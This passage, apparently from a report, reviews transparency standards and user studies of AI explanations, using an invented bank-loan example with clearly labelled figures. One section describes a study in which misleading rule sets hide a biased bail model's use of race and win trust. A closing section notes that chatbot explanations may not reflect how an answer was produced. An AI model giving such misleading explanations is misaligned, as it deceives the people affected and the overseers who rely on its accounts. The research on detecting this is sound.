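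By this definition, judging whether an explanation is meaningful requires finding out what its recipients understood. But the report is voluntary guidance, and it neither requires organisations to test explanations nor sets a share of readers who must understand them. NIST's later AI Risk Management Framework, quoted in *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, similarly calls for information "tailored to the role or knowledge" of the people concerned.

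IEEE 7001, a 2021 standard from the engineers' association IEEE, is more specific. It covers autonomous systems, including software such as chatbots, and sets separate transparency levels from 0 to 5 for users, the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. For users, a manual with example situations meets level 1, and interactive training meets level 2. At level 3, the user can ask why the system has just done something, and at level 4, what it would do in a hypothetical situation. At level 5, the system explains itself continuously and adapts to the user's needs.

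A loan officer with a level 4 system could ask what the applicant would have scored without the missed payment. The applicant doesn't operate the software, so arguably belongs to the general public, for whom the standard has a different, more modest set of levels. An assessor can check a level largely by confirming that the feature exists. A "why" button would work poorly if no loan officer understood its explanations, but the standard does not require a comprehension test with real users for level 3.

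The United Kingdom's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, which dates from 2021, addresses the public and specialists in a single two-tier record. It applies to public bodies, and the government made it mandatory for central departments in 2024. Tier 1 is a short, plain description of the tool and why the organisation uses it, with a contact address. Tier 2 is for readers such as researchers and journalists, and covers who is responsible for the tool, how it fits into decisions, the data, the model, and the risks.

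The government involved the public in designing this format through discussions run by the research firm BritainThinks, and the two tiers reflect what participants wanted. However, departments don't have to test each record on readers before publishing it, and a description can be badly written even if people like the format. The tiers also divide the material by how technical it is rather than by who needs it. The entry on appeals, for example, is in tier 2, although the people most likely to need it are those a decision has gone against.

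*Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz et al., 2023), a catalogue for developers and auditors from Germany's Fraunhofer institute IAIS, makes a similar division. It treats transparency to users and affected persons, transparency to experts, and auditability as separate areas of risk. An auditor using it has to assess each area separately, so thorough technical files can't make up for a letter that is useless to the person affected.

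### One loan in two documents

The bank's scoring formula shows how the two kinds of document depend on each other. The following model-card entry adds invented details, including how long each item stays on an applicant's record.

| Section | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model details | Version 3. Score = 520 + 4 × (full years of account history) − 30 × (missed payments) − 10 × (recent credit applications). Missed payments count for six years and applications for six months. |
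| Intended use | Personal loans. Unsuitable for mortgages and business loans. |
| Factors | District where the applicant lives |
| Metrics | False refusals: the share of people who would repay a loan but score below the pass mark of 560 |
| Evaluation data | 2,000 people who would repay, 1,000 from each of two districts |
| Training data | The bank's past loans |
| Quantitative analyses | False refusals: 5% in District A, 15% in District B |
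| Ethical considerations | A false refusal can push people towards more expensive credit. |
| Caveats and recommendations | The bank had to estimate which refused applicants would have repaid. It should investigate the gap between the districts. |

The applicant would receive something like this:

> We have refused your loan application. Our software gave you a score of 510, and we lend at 560 or above. Your ten years of account history added 40 points. You lost 30 points for a payment you missed three years ago, and 20 points for two credit applications in the past six months. If you make no more credit applications, your score will rise to 530 in six months, which is still too low. The missed payment will stop counting in three years. If you have missed no other payments and made no recent applications by then, your score under our current rules will be 572. If any of these facts is wrong,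 you can call us, and a member of staff will correct it and look at your application again.

The two documents share surprisingly little.

| Fact | Model card | Notice |
|---|---|---|
| The applicant's record and score | No | Yes |
| The pass mark | Yes | Yes |
| The complete formula | Yes | No |
| How long each item counts | Yes, as a general rule | Yes, for this applicant |
| False refusals in each district | Yes | No |
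| Unsuitable uses | Yes | No |
| How to correct a mistake | No | Yes |

The bank could not write the notice from the applicant's file alone. To work out the score in three years, it needs the number of points for each year of history and the rule that missed payments count for six years:

520 + 4 × 13 = 572

Anyone who checks the notice needs the same information. Suppose the bank's letter wrongly stated that missed payments count for only four years. The applicant's would then seem to expire in one year, and the letter would promise a score of

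520 + 4 × 11 = 564

The applicant would wait a year, apply again, and actually score

520 + 4 × 11 − 30 = 534

The bank would refuse them a second time. The letter is clear and its arithmetic is correct, so someone would have to compare it with the technical record to find the error.

A published model card will often have too little detail for someone to check an applicant's score. Mitchell and colleagues ask for the type of model and its decision thresholds, but they let companies withhold proprietary details, and a lender might well regard its model's weights as proprietary. Whoever checks the score may therefore need access to the lender's internal files, including the applicant's own data and the version of the software that produced the score. A version number at the bottom of the notice would not burden the applicant and would let an adviser or regulator ask for the right record.

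An auditor, by contrast, can find the gap between the districts without seeing a notice, although that gap may be why somebody in District B received one.

### Readers are missing from the evidence

Audits of documents can establish what a developer has disclosed and left out, but not whether anybody opened the document, understood it or did anything differently afterwards. The notice above has the same weakness, even though it seems clear. Some applicants might overlook the words "under our current rules" and take 572 as a promise of a loan. Others might stop at the first paragraph and never learn that they can have a mistake corrected.

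Asking people what they want to know would not settle what a document should contain either. *Understanding Stakeholders' Perceptions and Needs Across the LLM Supply Chain* (Balayn, Corti and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with 71 people who develop or use language models, including engineers, lawyers and end users who were not AI experts. Many of the items on earlier researchers' documentation lists never came up. The participants were recruited through the researchers' professional network, and loan applicants might have named other things. Still, people rarely ask for information they don't know they need. Some of the participants who deployed AI systems said they were unaware of the harms these could cause, and so could not ask about them. An applicant in District B is equally unlikely to ask for false refusals by district, so a document that answered only applicants' own questions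 would omit that information.

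## Experiments on whether lay people understand explanations

The judges in Bayreuth decided that a list of recalculated scores would be comprehensible without testing one on anyone. Researchers who invent explanation methods often skip this test too. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025) identified 18,254 papers on explainable AI in Scopus, a research database. Only 253 mentioned human evaluation in the title or abstract. A check of those 253 found that 128, or 0.7% of the total, reported a test with people.

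The true share is probably much higher. The search looked for phrases such as "user evaluation" and "human experiment", so it would have missed an abstract that mentioned only "a user study with 200 participants". Suh and colleagues cite an earlier survey of 300 papers from leading AI conferences, one in five of which included an evaluation with users. They also point out that even if their own figure were ten times too low, the true share would be only 7%. By any of these figures, most papers that offer an explanation method contain no evidence that anyone understands its explanations.

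The 128 tests also vary in quality. Thirteen papers did not state how many people took part, and some others relied on two or three experts. Many evaluations consisted of questions such as "Do you think this is explainable – yes or no?", which at best measure whether people say they understand. Questions with right answers are harder to write, because people can often guess the answer without learning anything from the explanation.

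### Twelve questions about university admissions

Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI*, avoided the guessing problem. They recruited 199 people in the United States through Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. About 70% said they knew little or nothing about algorithms. They had to work out how software sorted applicants to a master's programme into four categories, from strong reject to strong accept. Like the bank's formula, the software added up weighted facts, fifteen per applicant, including test scores and grades.

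Each participant saw one of five displays, assigned at random. The simplest listed the facts that the software considered. The other four showed applicants' details and the software's decision on each applicant. Two of these four also had a bar chart showing how the weighted facts added up to the decision. Of the four, one with the chart and one without were interactive, so participants could change an applicant's details and see what the software would then decide.

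Participants answered twelve questions and could earn a bonus of up to three dollars for correct answers. One question asked whether an applicant would gain more from raising their verbal test score from 150 to 165 or from raising their quantitative score by the same amount. Another asked which of three applicants had the best chance. In three questions, the researchers hid an attribute's name and asked what would happen if its value went up. Most people would say that better grades help an applicant, even without understanding the display, but nobody can guess the effect of "Unnamed Attribute 1". Participants also rated the statement "I understand the admission algorithm" from 1 to 7.

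The averages in this table follow from the study's regression results.

| Display | Correct answers out of 12 | Reported understanding (1–7) | Minutes spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of facts | 4.6 | 4.7 | 4.8 |
| Static, no chart | 5.2 | 5.0 | 5.9 |
| Static, with chart | 6.0 | 5.0 | 7.5 |
| Interactive, no chart | 6.9 | 5.3 | 10.0 |
| Interactive, with chart | 7.5 | 5.4 | 11.9 |

Letting people change the details helped most, adding about two correct answers to their scores. Cheng and colleagues write that all four displays improved scores, but the gain from the static display without a chart is too small to distinguish from chance. People who could only browse past decisions therefore learned little, if anything, about how the software worked.

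People who saw the chart answered about one more question correctly, but they did not rate their understanding detectably higher. Cheng and colleagues suspect that the chart made people aware of how complicated the software was, which led them to underrate what they had learned. A university that had only asked for ratings would have concluded that showing the weights did not help.

The ratings also poorly predicted which participants had understood. People with a bachelor's degree answered about one more question correctly than people without one, but did not rate their understanding higher. People who were more comfortable with technology gave higher ratings but did not score better.

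Even the most successful group got more than a third of the questions wrong after spending twelve minutes on the task, although the model was linear, a type specialists consider among the easiest to explain. It is also unclear how widely the advantage of interactive displays applies. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), a survey of user studies, found mixed results on whether they improve understanding.

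### The illusion of explanatory depth

Other experiments have found that people overrate their understanding. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) recounts how the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil showed in 2002 that people believe they know how things like bicycles and zips work, but lose that confidence when asked for a detailed explanation. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth.

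In 2021, Michael Chromik and colleagues looked for the same illusion in people who read AI explanations. Participants saw feature importance explanations of single results and drew conclusions from them about how the model behaved in general. Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, report that Chromik's participants overestimated how much they had understood. A refused borrower who learned that they had lost 30 points for a missed payment could easily make the same mistake and warn a friend to expect the same loss. If the bank applied the twelve-year rule described earlier, a friend with a long account history would lose only 5.

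In 2022, Andrew Bell and colleagues compared how well people understood an opaque model and two simple ones on problems from public policy. One simple model was linear, and the other was a decision tree, which reaches its result through a series of yes-or-no questions. The researchers asked people to predict a model's output or name its most important input. According to Xuan and colleagues' summary, people could find the opaque model just as explainable as the simple ones, possibly because the simple models gave them more information than they could absorb. Some people also wrongly assumed that the first question in a decision tree must concern the most important input.

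Bell's finding weakens the view that a right to explanation is feasible only when the model is simple enough to interpret. A simple model lets an expert check an explanation against the real calculation, which is a good reason to prefer one for loans, but the applicant may still not understand the calculation or the explanation.

People's reported understanding of an explanation can be almost unrelated to their measured understanding. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) trained AI systems to play the arcade game Ms. Pac-Man with one of four goals: eat dots, hunt ghosts, stay alive, or lose a life as fast as possible. They showed explanations of the systems' play to 100 people in North America and the United Kingdom and asked which goal each system was pursuing. Random guesses would be right 25% of the time.

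| Explanation | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Video of a similar moment in the system's training | 53.0% |
| Graph and description of the points the system expected to earn | 34.9% |
| Sentence describing the next move | 28.7% |
| Heat map of the parts of the screen that influenced the next move | 22.5% |

Of the four explanations, only the video helped people do better than guessing across the goals. People did well with the graph for one goal, losing a life, because it was the only goal with negative points. The heat map misled people, whose most common answer was wrong for every goal. People's ratings of how well they understood an explanation, or how easy it made the task, did not correlate with their accuracy for any of the four. With the sentence describing the next move, more confident people were right less often.

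The result from Towers and colleagues counts against studies that rely on ratings, although they were studying tools for finding faults in game-playing software, which are very different from a refusal letter. Researchers still publish studies that rely on ratings. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), people rated their understanding of charts about AI systems with and without an explanation written by a language model. The explanations raised ratings most for the two charts that people had found hardest, by 0.41 from 3.11 and by 0.53 from 3.37. The researchers acknowledge that overconfidence might account for this. Because the study didn't ask questions with right answers, it is impossible to tell whether the explanations taught people something or only reassured them.

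### Easy to read and easy to misread

In most of these experiments, people failed because they learned too little from an explanation. People can also draw conclusions that an explanation doesn't support, and Xuan and colleagues designed their experiment to measure this over-interpretation separately.

Their participants were 200 crowd workers in the United Kingdom, about 70% of whom had no background in science or technology. The scenario was a home health service that uses measurements such as age, blood glucose and body mass index (BMI) to predict whether somebody has a high risk of a chronic disease. Half the participants saw explanations of a linear model and half saw explanations of a decision tree. Both models were transparent, so the researchers could make every explanation faithful, and nobody's mistakes could be due to a false explanation. Each participant saw four types:

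- the whole model, either as an equation with its weights or as a diagram of the tree
- a bar chart of how much each measurement matters to the model overall
- a chart of how one person's prediction would change if two of their measurements varied
- a counterfactual explanation in a single sentence, giving the glucose level and BMI at which one person's prediction would have been different

The bar chart describes the model's behaviour across everyone, unlike the feature importance explanations in the loan example, which show how each input affected one applicant's score.

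For each explanation, participants judged two statements as "true", "false" or "cannot infer from the explanation". The explanation contained the answer to one statement. The other was on a related subject, but the explanation didn't show whether it was true, so the right answer was "cannot infer". With the bar chart, one such statement was that a higher BMI and insulin level would increase the predicted risk. The chart showed how much these measurements affected the prediction, but not whether they raised or lowered it.

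| Explanation | Right about what it showed | Recognised what it did not show |
|---|---|---|
| Chart of two measurements | 85% | About 24% |
| Bar chart of overall importance | 68% | About 20% |
| Counterfactual | 53% | 39% |
| Whole model | 50% | About 27% |

The approximate figures are estimates based on the study's regression results. Random guessing would be right a third of the time, and with three of the four explanations people did worse than that on the second kind of statement. "Cannot infer" was the right answer to four of the eight statements, but participants chose it less than twice on average. Some of this may be a habit from school, where test questions normally have an answer. A refused applicant probably wants an answer even more than someone taking a test does.

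Xuan and colleagues conclude that the explanations people find easiest are also the ones they misread most, but their evidence supports only the narrower claim that people were significantly better at recognising the limits of the counterfactual than those of the other three explanations. The differences between the two easy charts and the whole model are small enough to be due to chance, and the whole model was hard to understand as well as easy to misread. Each explanation also had its own statements, one of each kind, so some statements may have been harder than others.

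Participants who understood more of what the explanations showed were no worse at recognising what the explanations left out, and people with more education tended to do better at both. The results therefore don't suggest that a bank should write less clearly. But even when people score highly on a test of a disclosure's contents, many of them may still over-interpret it.

Participants' confidence would not have revealed the problem either. When an explanation contained the answer, people who got it right were more confident than people who got it wrong. When it did not, people who misread the bar chart or the whole model were more confident than those who read it correctly. There was no clear difference for the other two explanations.

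The same mistake could cost a loan applicant dearly. According to the invented averages used earlier, account history changes an applicant's score by 32 points, missed payments by 30 and recent credit applications by 10. Suppose that the bank sends everyone it refuses a bar chart that divides up these 72 points:

account history: 32 / 72 = 44%

missed payments: 30 / 72 = 42%

recent applications: 10 / 72 = 14%

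The applicant reads every number on the chart correctly, sees that account history matters most, and concludes that the bank refused them because ten years is too short. They decide they can only wait, and meanwhile they apply to other lenders because applications hardly seem to matter. The chart is accurate, but it describes applicants in general, so it doesn't support any of these conclusions. Ten years of history would have been enough for this applicant without the missed payment and the recent applications, and each new application takes another ten points off their score.

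### When more information does not help

Xuan and colleagues suggested combining explanations so that each covers the gaps in another, and *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI* (2025) developed the idea. Three of the researchers who ran the 2023 experiment have since tested this approach and found that it may not be enough.

For *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) first interviewed nine people who had applied for a credit card and had no training in machine learning. The interviewees considered the case of "Alex", who wanted a higher credit limit and had received a score of 31 from a neural network. They looked at a feature importance chart for Alex's score, a counterfactual explanation, and curves showing how the score would change if one factor varied and the others stayed the same. For each one, they had to say which three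 factors mattered most, whether a particular factor had counted for or against Alex, whether increasing it would raise or lower the score, and what Alex could change to reach 50. None of the explanations contained all four answers.

The interviewees generally read correctly what the explanations showed. But when an explanation lacked the answer, they rarely noticed and instead made an assumption about how the explanation worked. All nine assumed that the shape or size of a curve showed how important the factor was. Seven thought that the factors named in the counterfactual must be the most important ones. Four thought the feature importance chart showed whether a factor should go up or down, and one of them reasoned that if a factor had counted against Alex, its value must be too low. Common sense would stop anyone from applying that reasoning to missed payments, but it wouldn't help with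 existing loans, because many people don't know whether lenders prefer an applicant to have more of them or fewer.

The researchers then showed the interviewees all three explanations side by side, which together contained every answer. People tended to settle on a favourite and interpret the others to fit it. One had already ranked the factors by their curves, saw that the feature importance chart seemed to match, and took this as confirmation that curves show importance. Finally, the interviewees used a chatbot that answered each question with the right type of explanation. Some misreadings persisted because the chatbot never told people what was wrong with their original inference. One interviewee read the correct explanation of importance and still preferred to use the curves.

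These interviews are good evidence of how a misreading can persist after people receive more information, but with only nine participants and no comparison group, they can't show how often this happens.

Xuan and colleagues next ran an online experiment with 316 people, most of whom knew little about AI. About half saw feature importance charts and half saw curves. Within each half, the researchers randomly divided people into three groups. The first group received only the explanation, with a short note about what it showed. The second could also question a chatbot, which told them when the explanation could not answer their question and why. The third had a chatbot that did the same but then offered another explanation that could answer the question. People with a chatbot had to ask it at least five questions about each of two sample applicants.

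The researchers then took the chatbots away and asked everyone ten questions about two new applicants. The explanations contained the answers to four. For the other six, the right answer was "cannot tell from this explanation". The table shows how often people answered those six correctly.

| Support | Feature importance chart | Curves |
|---|---|---|
| Short note only | 28.7% | 16.4% |
| Chatbot that stated the limits | 49.7% | 34.3% |
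| Chatbot that stated the limits and offered another explanation | 65.7% | 60.6% |

Stating the limits seems to have helped, but the first group had no chatbot and spent about six minutes less on the study, so some of the improvement may come from practice. The chatbots could also have taught people to answer "cannot tell" whenever they were unsure. That probably doesn't explain all of the improvement, because among people who saw feature importance charts, those with either chatbot also did better on the questions that the chart did answer. They got 79% and 80% right, compared with 68% for those with only the note, and indiscriminate "cannot tell" answers would have lowered their scores.

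The difference between the two chatbots is firmer evidence, because both groups asked questions for a similar length of time. Offering a suitable second explanation, after stating the limits of the first, added 16 percentage points for the charts and 26 for the curves. No group in the experiment received extra explanations without a statement of limits, so the nine interviews are still the only evidence that extra explanations alone don't reliably correct mistakes.

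Ratings would again not have shown most of this. Overall accuracy rose from 49% with the note alone to 76% with the fuller chatbot for the charts, and from 40% to 72% for the curves, but the three groups did not differ significantly in how easy they said the explanations were to understand. Among people who saw the charts, those who learned only about the charts' limits rated them as less detailed than the first group did, even though the charts were of the same type. A bank that cared mainly about customer satisfaction would therefore have a reason not to mention limits.

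A single explanation easily falls short of what people want to know. An automated count classed 77.5% of the questions participants asked the chatbots as ones that the explanation on the screen could not answer. When that explanation was a feature importance chart, the most common of these questions were about what the applicant could do to change the result, which a refused applicant would want to know and the chart doesn't cover.

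The bank can't hold a conversation by letter, but it could print a warning under its bar chart: "This chart describes all our applicants. It does not show why we refused you. Your own reasons are on the next page." It is unclear whether a printed warning would work as well as a chatbot. The first group was given a short note describing what the explanation showed, and most of them still over-interpreted the explanation. The warning would at least address the specific mistake, as the chatbots did. Any explanation leaves out far more than a letter could list, so the bank could warn against only a few mistakes and would first have to find out which ones its readers make.

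### The same six sentences in a different order

The experiments so far have varied what people are told. Munduku and Negre (2026), in *Learning from How Users Interpret*, tested whether it helps to keep all the sentences but arrange them to suit the individual reader. The experiment, published in November, involved 122 unpaid volunteers from university lecture halls, social media and a group of doctoral students.

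The volunteers first wrote, in their own words, their impressions of four offers, such as a mobile phone plan and a home-cleaning service. Software analysed which kinds of detail, such as price or location, each person emphasised and which they tended to mention together. In a later session, the volunteers read recommendations for a film, an exhibition, a cooking workshop and a concert. Each recommendation came with six sentences of explanation, and one of four procedures determined their order. The volunteers then answered two multiple-choice questions about each recommendation. One asked for a fact, and the other required them to combine at least two pieces of information.

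| Basis for the order of the sentences | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| The reader's own earlier writing | 86.5% |
| Another volunteer's writing | 66.0% |
| The average of all the other volunteers | 63.9% |
| A language model that had the reader's profile and the text | 73.0% |

Here reported understanding moved in the same direction as measured understanding. Of the people who read the text in their own order, 63% agreed that they had understood it, compared with 33% to 44% for the other procedures. So ratings aren't always misleading, but researchers can only learn when to trust them by also measuring understanding.

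An improvement of 14 to 23 percentage points is large for a change that adds no information. But for one of the four recommendations, the language model's order produced more correct answers than the reader's own, 78% against 73%. The text also disappeared before the questions came up, so the scores partly reflect memory, whereas a refused applicant can reread a letter. And the sentences described the event, including its price and how to get there, rather than how a system had reached a decision about the reader.

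A bank could hardly ask loan applicants for writing samples to rearrange their refusal letters, and many would rightly object if it did. The experiment is more useful as a warning about tests, because a letter in which every sentence is clear may still fail if important information comes after many readers have stopped paying attention. In the invented refusal notice, the offer to correct mistakes comes last.

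### Paid volunteers and refused applicants

Experiments like these are good for comparing explanations because, when researchers assign people to explanations at random, a large difference in scores is probably due to the explanations. The admissions study, with 199 participants, could therefore establish that an interactive display taught more than a list did, even though none of the participants was applying to the university.

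The percentages don't carry over to bank customers, and it isn't clear whether they are too high or too low. In the 2023 experiment, 64% of participants had at least a bachelor's degree, and more than a third had taken part in similar studies before. Both groups may read explanations better than the average refused applicant. The participants were also calm and had agreed to concentrate for about 15 minutes. But they had only a few pounds or dollars to gain and were reading about strangers. A refused applicant knows their own financial history, has a strong reason to read carefully, and can show the letter to a friend or a debt adviser.

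If paid and fairly well-educated volunteers commonly misread a faithful chart, applicants may well misread it too. But the experiments can't show how many would, or whether those who did would give up, complain or apply elsewhere. The questions were also mostly about how a model behaves. Participants were never asked to find a wrong fact in a file, though for some applicants that is the most valuable thing an explanation could help them do. Separate experiments test whether explanations help people notice a system's mistakes.

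A bank or regulator could nevertheless use the method with people the bank has recently refused. They would read the invented notice and answer at least two questions. The first might ask what will happen if they make no more credit applications for six months. According to the notice, their score will rise to 530 and still be too low. The second might ask whether the bank will give them a loan in three years. The right answer is "cannot tell", because the notice's forecast of 572 depends on the bank's rules and the applicant's own record until then.

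The test would need more people than one might expect. If 70 out of 100 answer a question correctly, the usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.70 × 0.30 / 100) ≈ 0.09

so the true share among refused applicants could plausibly be anywhere from 61% to 79%. If the regulator required two-thirds of readers to understand the notice, this result would not be enough to show that the bank had met the standard. With 400 people and the same share of correct answers, the range would narrow to between about 65.5% and 74.5%, which still includes two-thirds.

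## Experiments on whether explanations improve people's judgement

Someone can understand an explanation perfectly and still miss a mistake. A loan officer might accept a wrong recommendation, or a refused applicant might not notice that the bank used somebody else's missed payment. Some researchers therefore measure what people do with an explanation. Most of these experiments concern reliance, meaning how far people act on a system's output. Reliance is appropriate if people accept the output when it is right and reject it when it is wrong.

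### Apartments with too many bathrooms

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four early experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the sale prices of New York apartments, most of them with the help of a price formula. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, and everyone who had a formula saw essentially the same predictions. The researchers varied whether the formula used two of the facts or all eight, and whether people could see its weights. The visible two-fact formula added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot.

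In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the two-fact formula were best at predicting its output. But in their own price estimates, they followed the formula no more closely than people given an eight-fact formula with hidden weights followed theirs. Following it more closely would have helped them, because the formula was more accurate than they were on ordinary apartments.

The researchers also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula ignored this odd combination, so the two extra bathrooms alone raised its prediction by

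2 × $350,000 = $700,000

People who could see the weights corrected this prediction less than people who could not. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices scaled down to a tenth, had the same result.

In the third experiment, 1,000 people wrote down their own estimates before they saw the formula, and visible weights made no difference to how well they corrected its prediction. The fourth experiment, with 800 people, suggests why. Visible weights again made people worse at correcting the prediction, unless a message warned them that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect the weights had distracted people from the apartment itself.

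A loan officer could make a similar mistake. Suppose a typing error turns an applicant's ten years of account history into 100. The officer checks the software's arithmetic,

520 + 4 × 100 − 30 − 20 = 870

finds it correct, and approves the loan. A warning that the account is older than its owner would have been more useful than the formula.

Visible formulas can still help the people who test a system. The researchers designed their odd apartments after seeing from their own formula that it would overvalue bathrooms. A developer or auditor with a week to examine the bank's software could do the same, but a loan officer with a queue of files probably could not.

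### Good advice and bad advice

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) pointed out a weakness in earlier evidence that explanations improve decisions. In the studies they reviewed, including one on loan defaults, people did better with an AI's explained advice than without it, but the AI did better still on its own. People in such a study can improve by agreeing with the AI more often, without learning when to agree.

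Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good. They recruited 1,626 crowd workers, who judged whether reviews of beer or books were positive, or answered questions from a law school admission test. Those who had the AI's help saw its recommendation and confidence level. Some also saw an explanation, either highlighted phrases in a review or a short written argument about a test question.

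On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence were right 89% of the time. When the phrases behind the recommendation were also highlighted, they were right 88% of the time. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on the other two tasks either.

These averages combine two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and the law school questions, explaining the AI's recommendation made people more accurate when the recommendation was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The following invented figures show how this could affect a loan officer who receives 100 recommendations, 80 of them right.

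| | Right recommendations accepted | Wrong recommendations rejected | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 72 of 80 | 14 of 20 | 86 |
| With explanations | 76 of 80 | 10 of 20 | 86 |

The bank would see no change in accuracy, but the officer would let through four more of the software's mistakes and make four fewer of their own.

The book reviews were an exception, because explanations helped people on that task when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues think most people could easily spot the AI's mistakes in the reviews and learned to be wary of the AI. Participants found out after every review whether they had been right. A loan officer never learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid, so the officer has much less chance to develop the same caution.

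Participants' opinions were again a poor guide to whether explanations improved their judgement. On the beer reviews, 70% of the people who saw explanations written by a person found the AI's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence, but the people who saw explanations were not significantly more accurate.

### Explanations with no content

Weller worried that deployers might soothe people with empty explanations, and this prompted an experiment with a diet app. In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (2019), Eiband, Buschek and colleagues asked 30 people to plan meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad. For lunch, the app recommended a salad and offered two alternatives.

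Ten people saw no explanations. Ten saw empty ones, such as that the app needed certain details "because they are necessary for the algorithm". The other ten learned how certain the app was of each recommendation, and that it used the details to work out calories and nutritional values. The table shows how many people in each group agreed with two statements, and how many chose the salad.

| | No explanation | Empty explanation | Real explanation |
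|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 | 9 | 10 |
| Felt they had understood how it processed the data | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| Chose the salad | 0 | 4 | 4 |

Two more people felt they had understood the app after an empty explanation than after a real one, but so small a difference means little. The groups were also too small for firm conclusions about the salad. If empty explanations had no effect, a difference at least as large as 0 against 4 would still occur about 9% of the time. All 30 participants also had a background in information technology, and they risked only a lunch they didn't want.

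Bad explanations don't always persuade people to trust an AI. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) found that people underestimated an image-recognition system's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues had people guess whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest. Fewer people followed an AI's advice when it gave bogus explanations than when it gave none.

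These results may be compatible. Someone who sees a system point to the wrong part of a picture has a reason to doubt it, but the diet app's empty sentences contained nothing to disagree with. A refusal letter saying that "our assessment took account of your financial circumstances" would be equally hard to dispute.

### A biased model with a respectable explanation

A detailed explanation can match nearly everything a system does and still hide the main objection to it. In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) showed this with software that predicts whether a defendant released on bail would flee or commit a crime. They asked 47 law students which facts such software should use. The students wanted it to consider earlier jail terms and missed court dates, and to ignore race and gender.

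The researchers then built a model that did the opposite. They also wrote three sets of rules that each closely imitated the model but mentioned different facts. Forty-one of the students saw either the model's actual rules or one of the imitations, and said whether they would trust the model enough to use it.

| What the students saw | Predictions that match the model's | Students who would trust the model |
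|---|---|---|
| The model's actual rules | 100% | 9.1% |
| Imitation with race, gender, jail terms and missed court dates | 98.9% | 10% |
| Imitation with none of these four | 97.3% | 70% |
| Imitation with jail terms and missed court dates only | 98.2% | 88% |

Only about ten students saw each version, but the differences are large enough that they are unlikely to be due to chance. All the students knew at least a little about bail decisions, so they were also better able than most people to judge such software.

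An explanation can leave out race and still match a racially biased model because other facts are correlated with race. The same could happen in lending. Suppose that another lender's software approves everyone in District A and refuses everyone in District B. Each district has 500 applicants. In District A, 490 own their homes and 10 rent, while in District B, 490 rent and 10 own. The lender explains that its software refuses people who rent. This rule predicts the software's decision correctly for

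(490 + 490) / 1,000 = 98%

of applicants, although the software ignores whether anyone rents.

A refused tenant in District B would understand the explanation and find it plausible. They might save for years to buy a home there, and the lender would refuse them again. An inspector who could run the software could discover the truth by entering the same application twice with only the district changed, but someone who had only the explanation and the decision on the tenant's application could not.

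Letting people explore a model may also help. Lakkaraju and Bastani let the six remaining students request different explanations, including how the model treated people of different races and genders, and only one of them trusted the model. Six people is a very small sample, and this safeguard depends on a tool that doesn't mislead users and on users who think to ask about race.

### Contesting a decision

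Applicants refused by a bank's software can choose whether to contest the decision but not whether to rely on the software, so the experiments on reliance apply to them only indirectly. Recent work on contesting decisions is mostly argument rather than experiment.

*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) argues that several common kinds of explanation, including counterfactuals, are of limited value to people who want to contest a decision. One ground for contesting is a false fact in the person's file that would change the result if somebody corrected it. Suppose that an applicant has ten years of account history and no recent credit applications, but their file contains another person's missed payment. Under the original formula, the software computes

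520 + 40 − 30 = 530

and the bank refuses the loan. The correct score is 560, which is enough. The bank could truthfully tell the applicant that eight more years of history would have brought the score to 562. That explanation does not mention the missed payment, so the applicant has no reason to check it. A list of points gained and lost would have revealed it.

Another paper, *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026), describes a broader objection that explanations of algorithms may miss the facts that made the difference, in which case an applicant would be contesting the wrong thing.

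Even a good explanation may not be enough for someone to contest a decision. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) distinguishes three problems: people may not know the reason for a decision, may have an explanation they can't verify or challenge, or may have evidence but nowhere to submit it. It argues that research and regulation concentrate on the first. The Austrian phone customer CK had the second, because the explanation she received apparently described a different calculation from the one used to refuse her.

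An experiment could test whether a bank's refusal letter helps people contest the right decisions. Researchers could give 200 people the same kind of letter, along with an imaginary person's financial records. In half the cases, the bank would have used false information. Participants would then say whether they would contest the refusal. The results below, for two kinds of letter, are invented.

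| | Contested when the bank had made a mistake | Contested when it had not |
|---|---|---|
| Letter A | 70 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Letter B | 60 of 100 | 15 of 100 |

Letter B helps people tell the two situations apart much better than Letter A does. A researcher who counted only justified complaints would prefer Letter A, and so might an applicant who could complain in two minutes at no cost. If complaining takes weeks, or if the bank has too few staff to read every complaint carefully, Letter B is better for applicants too.

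### Chatbots that argue for their answers

Researchers added the explanations to the systems in these experiments, but chatbots usually explain their answers in fluent prose without being asked. Their explanations are normally arguments that the answer is correct, and may have little to do with how the chatbot produced it.

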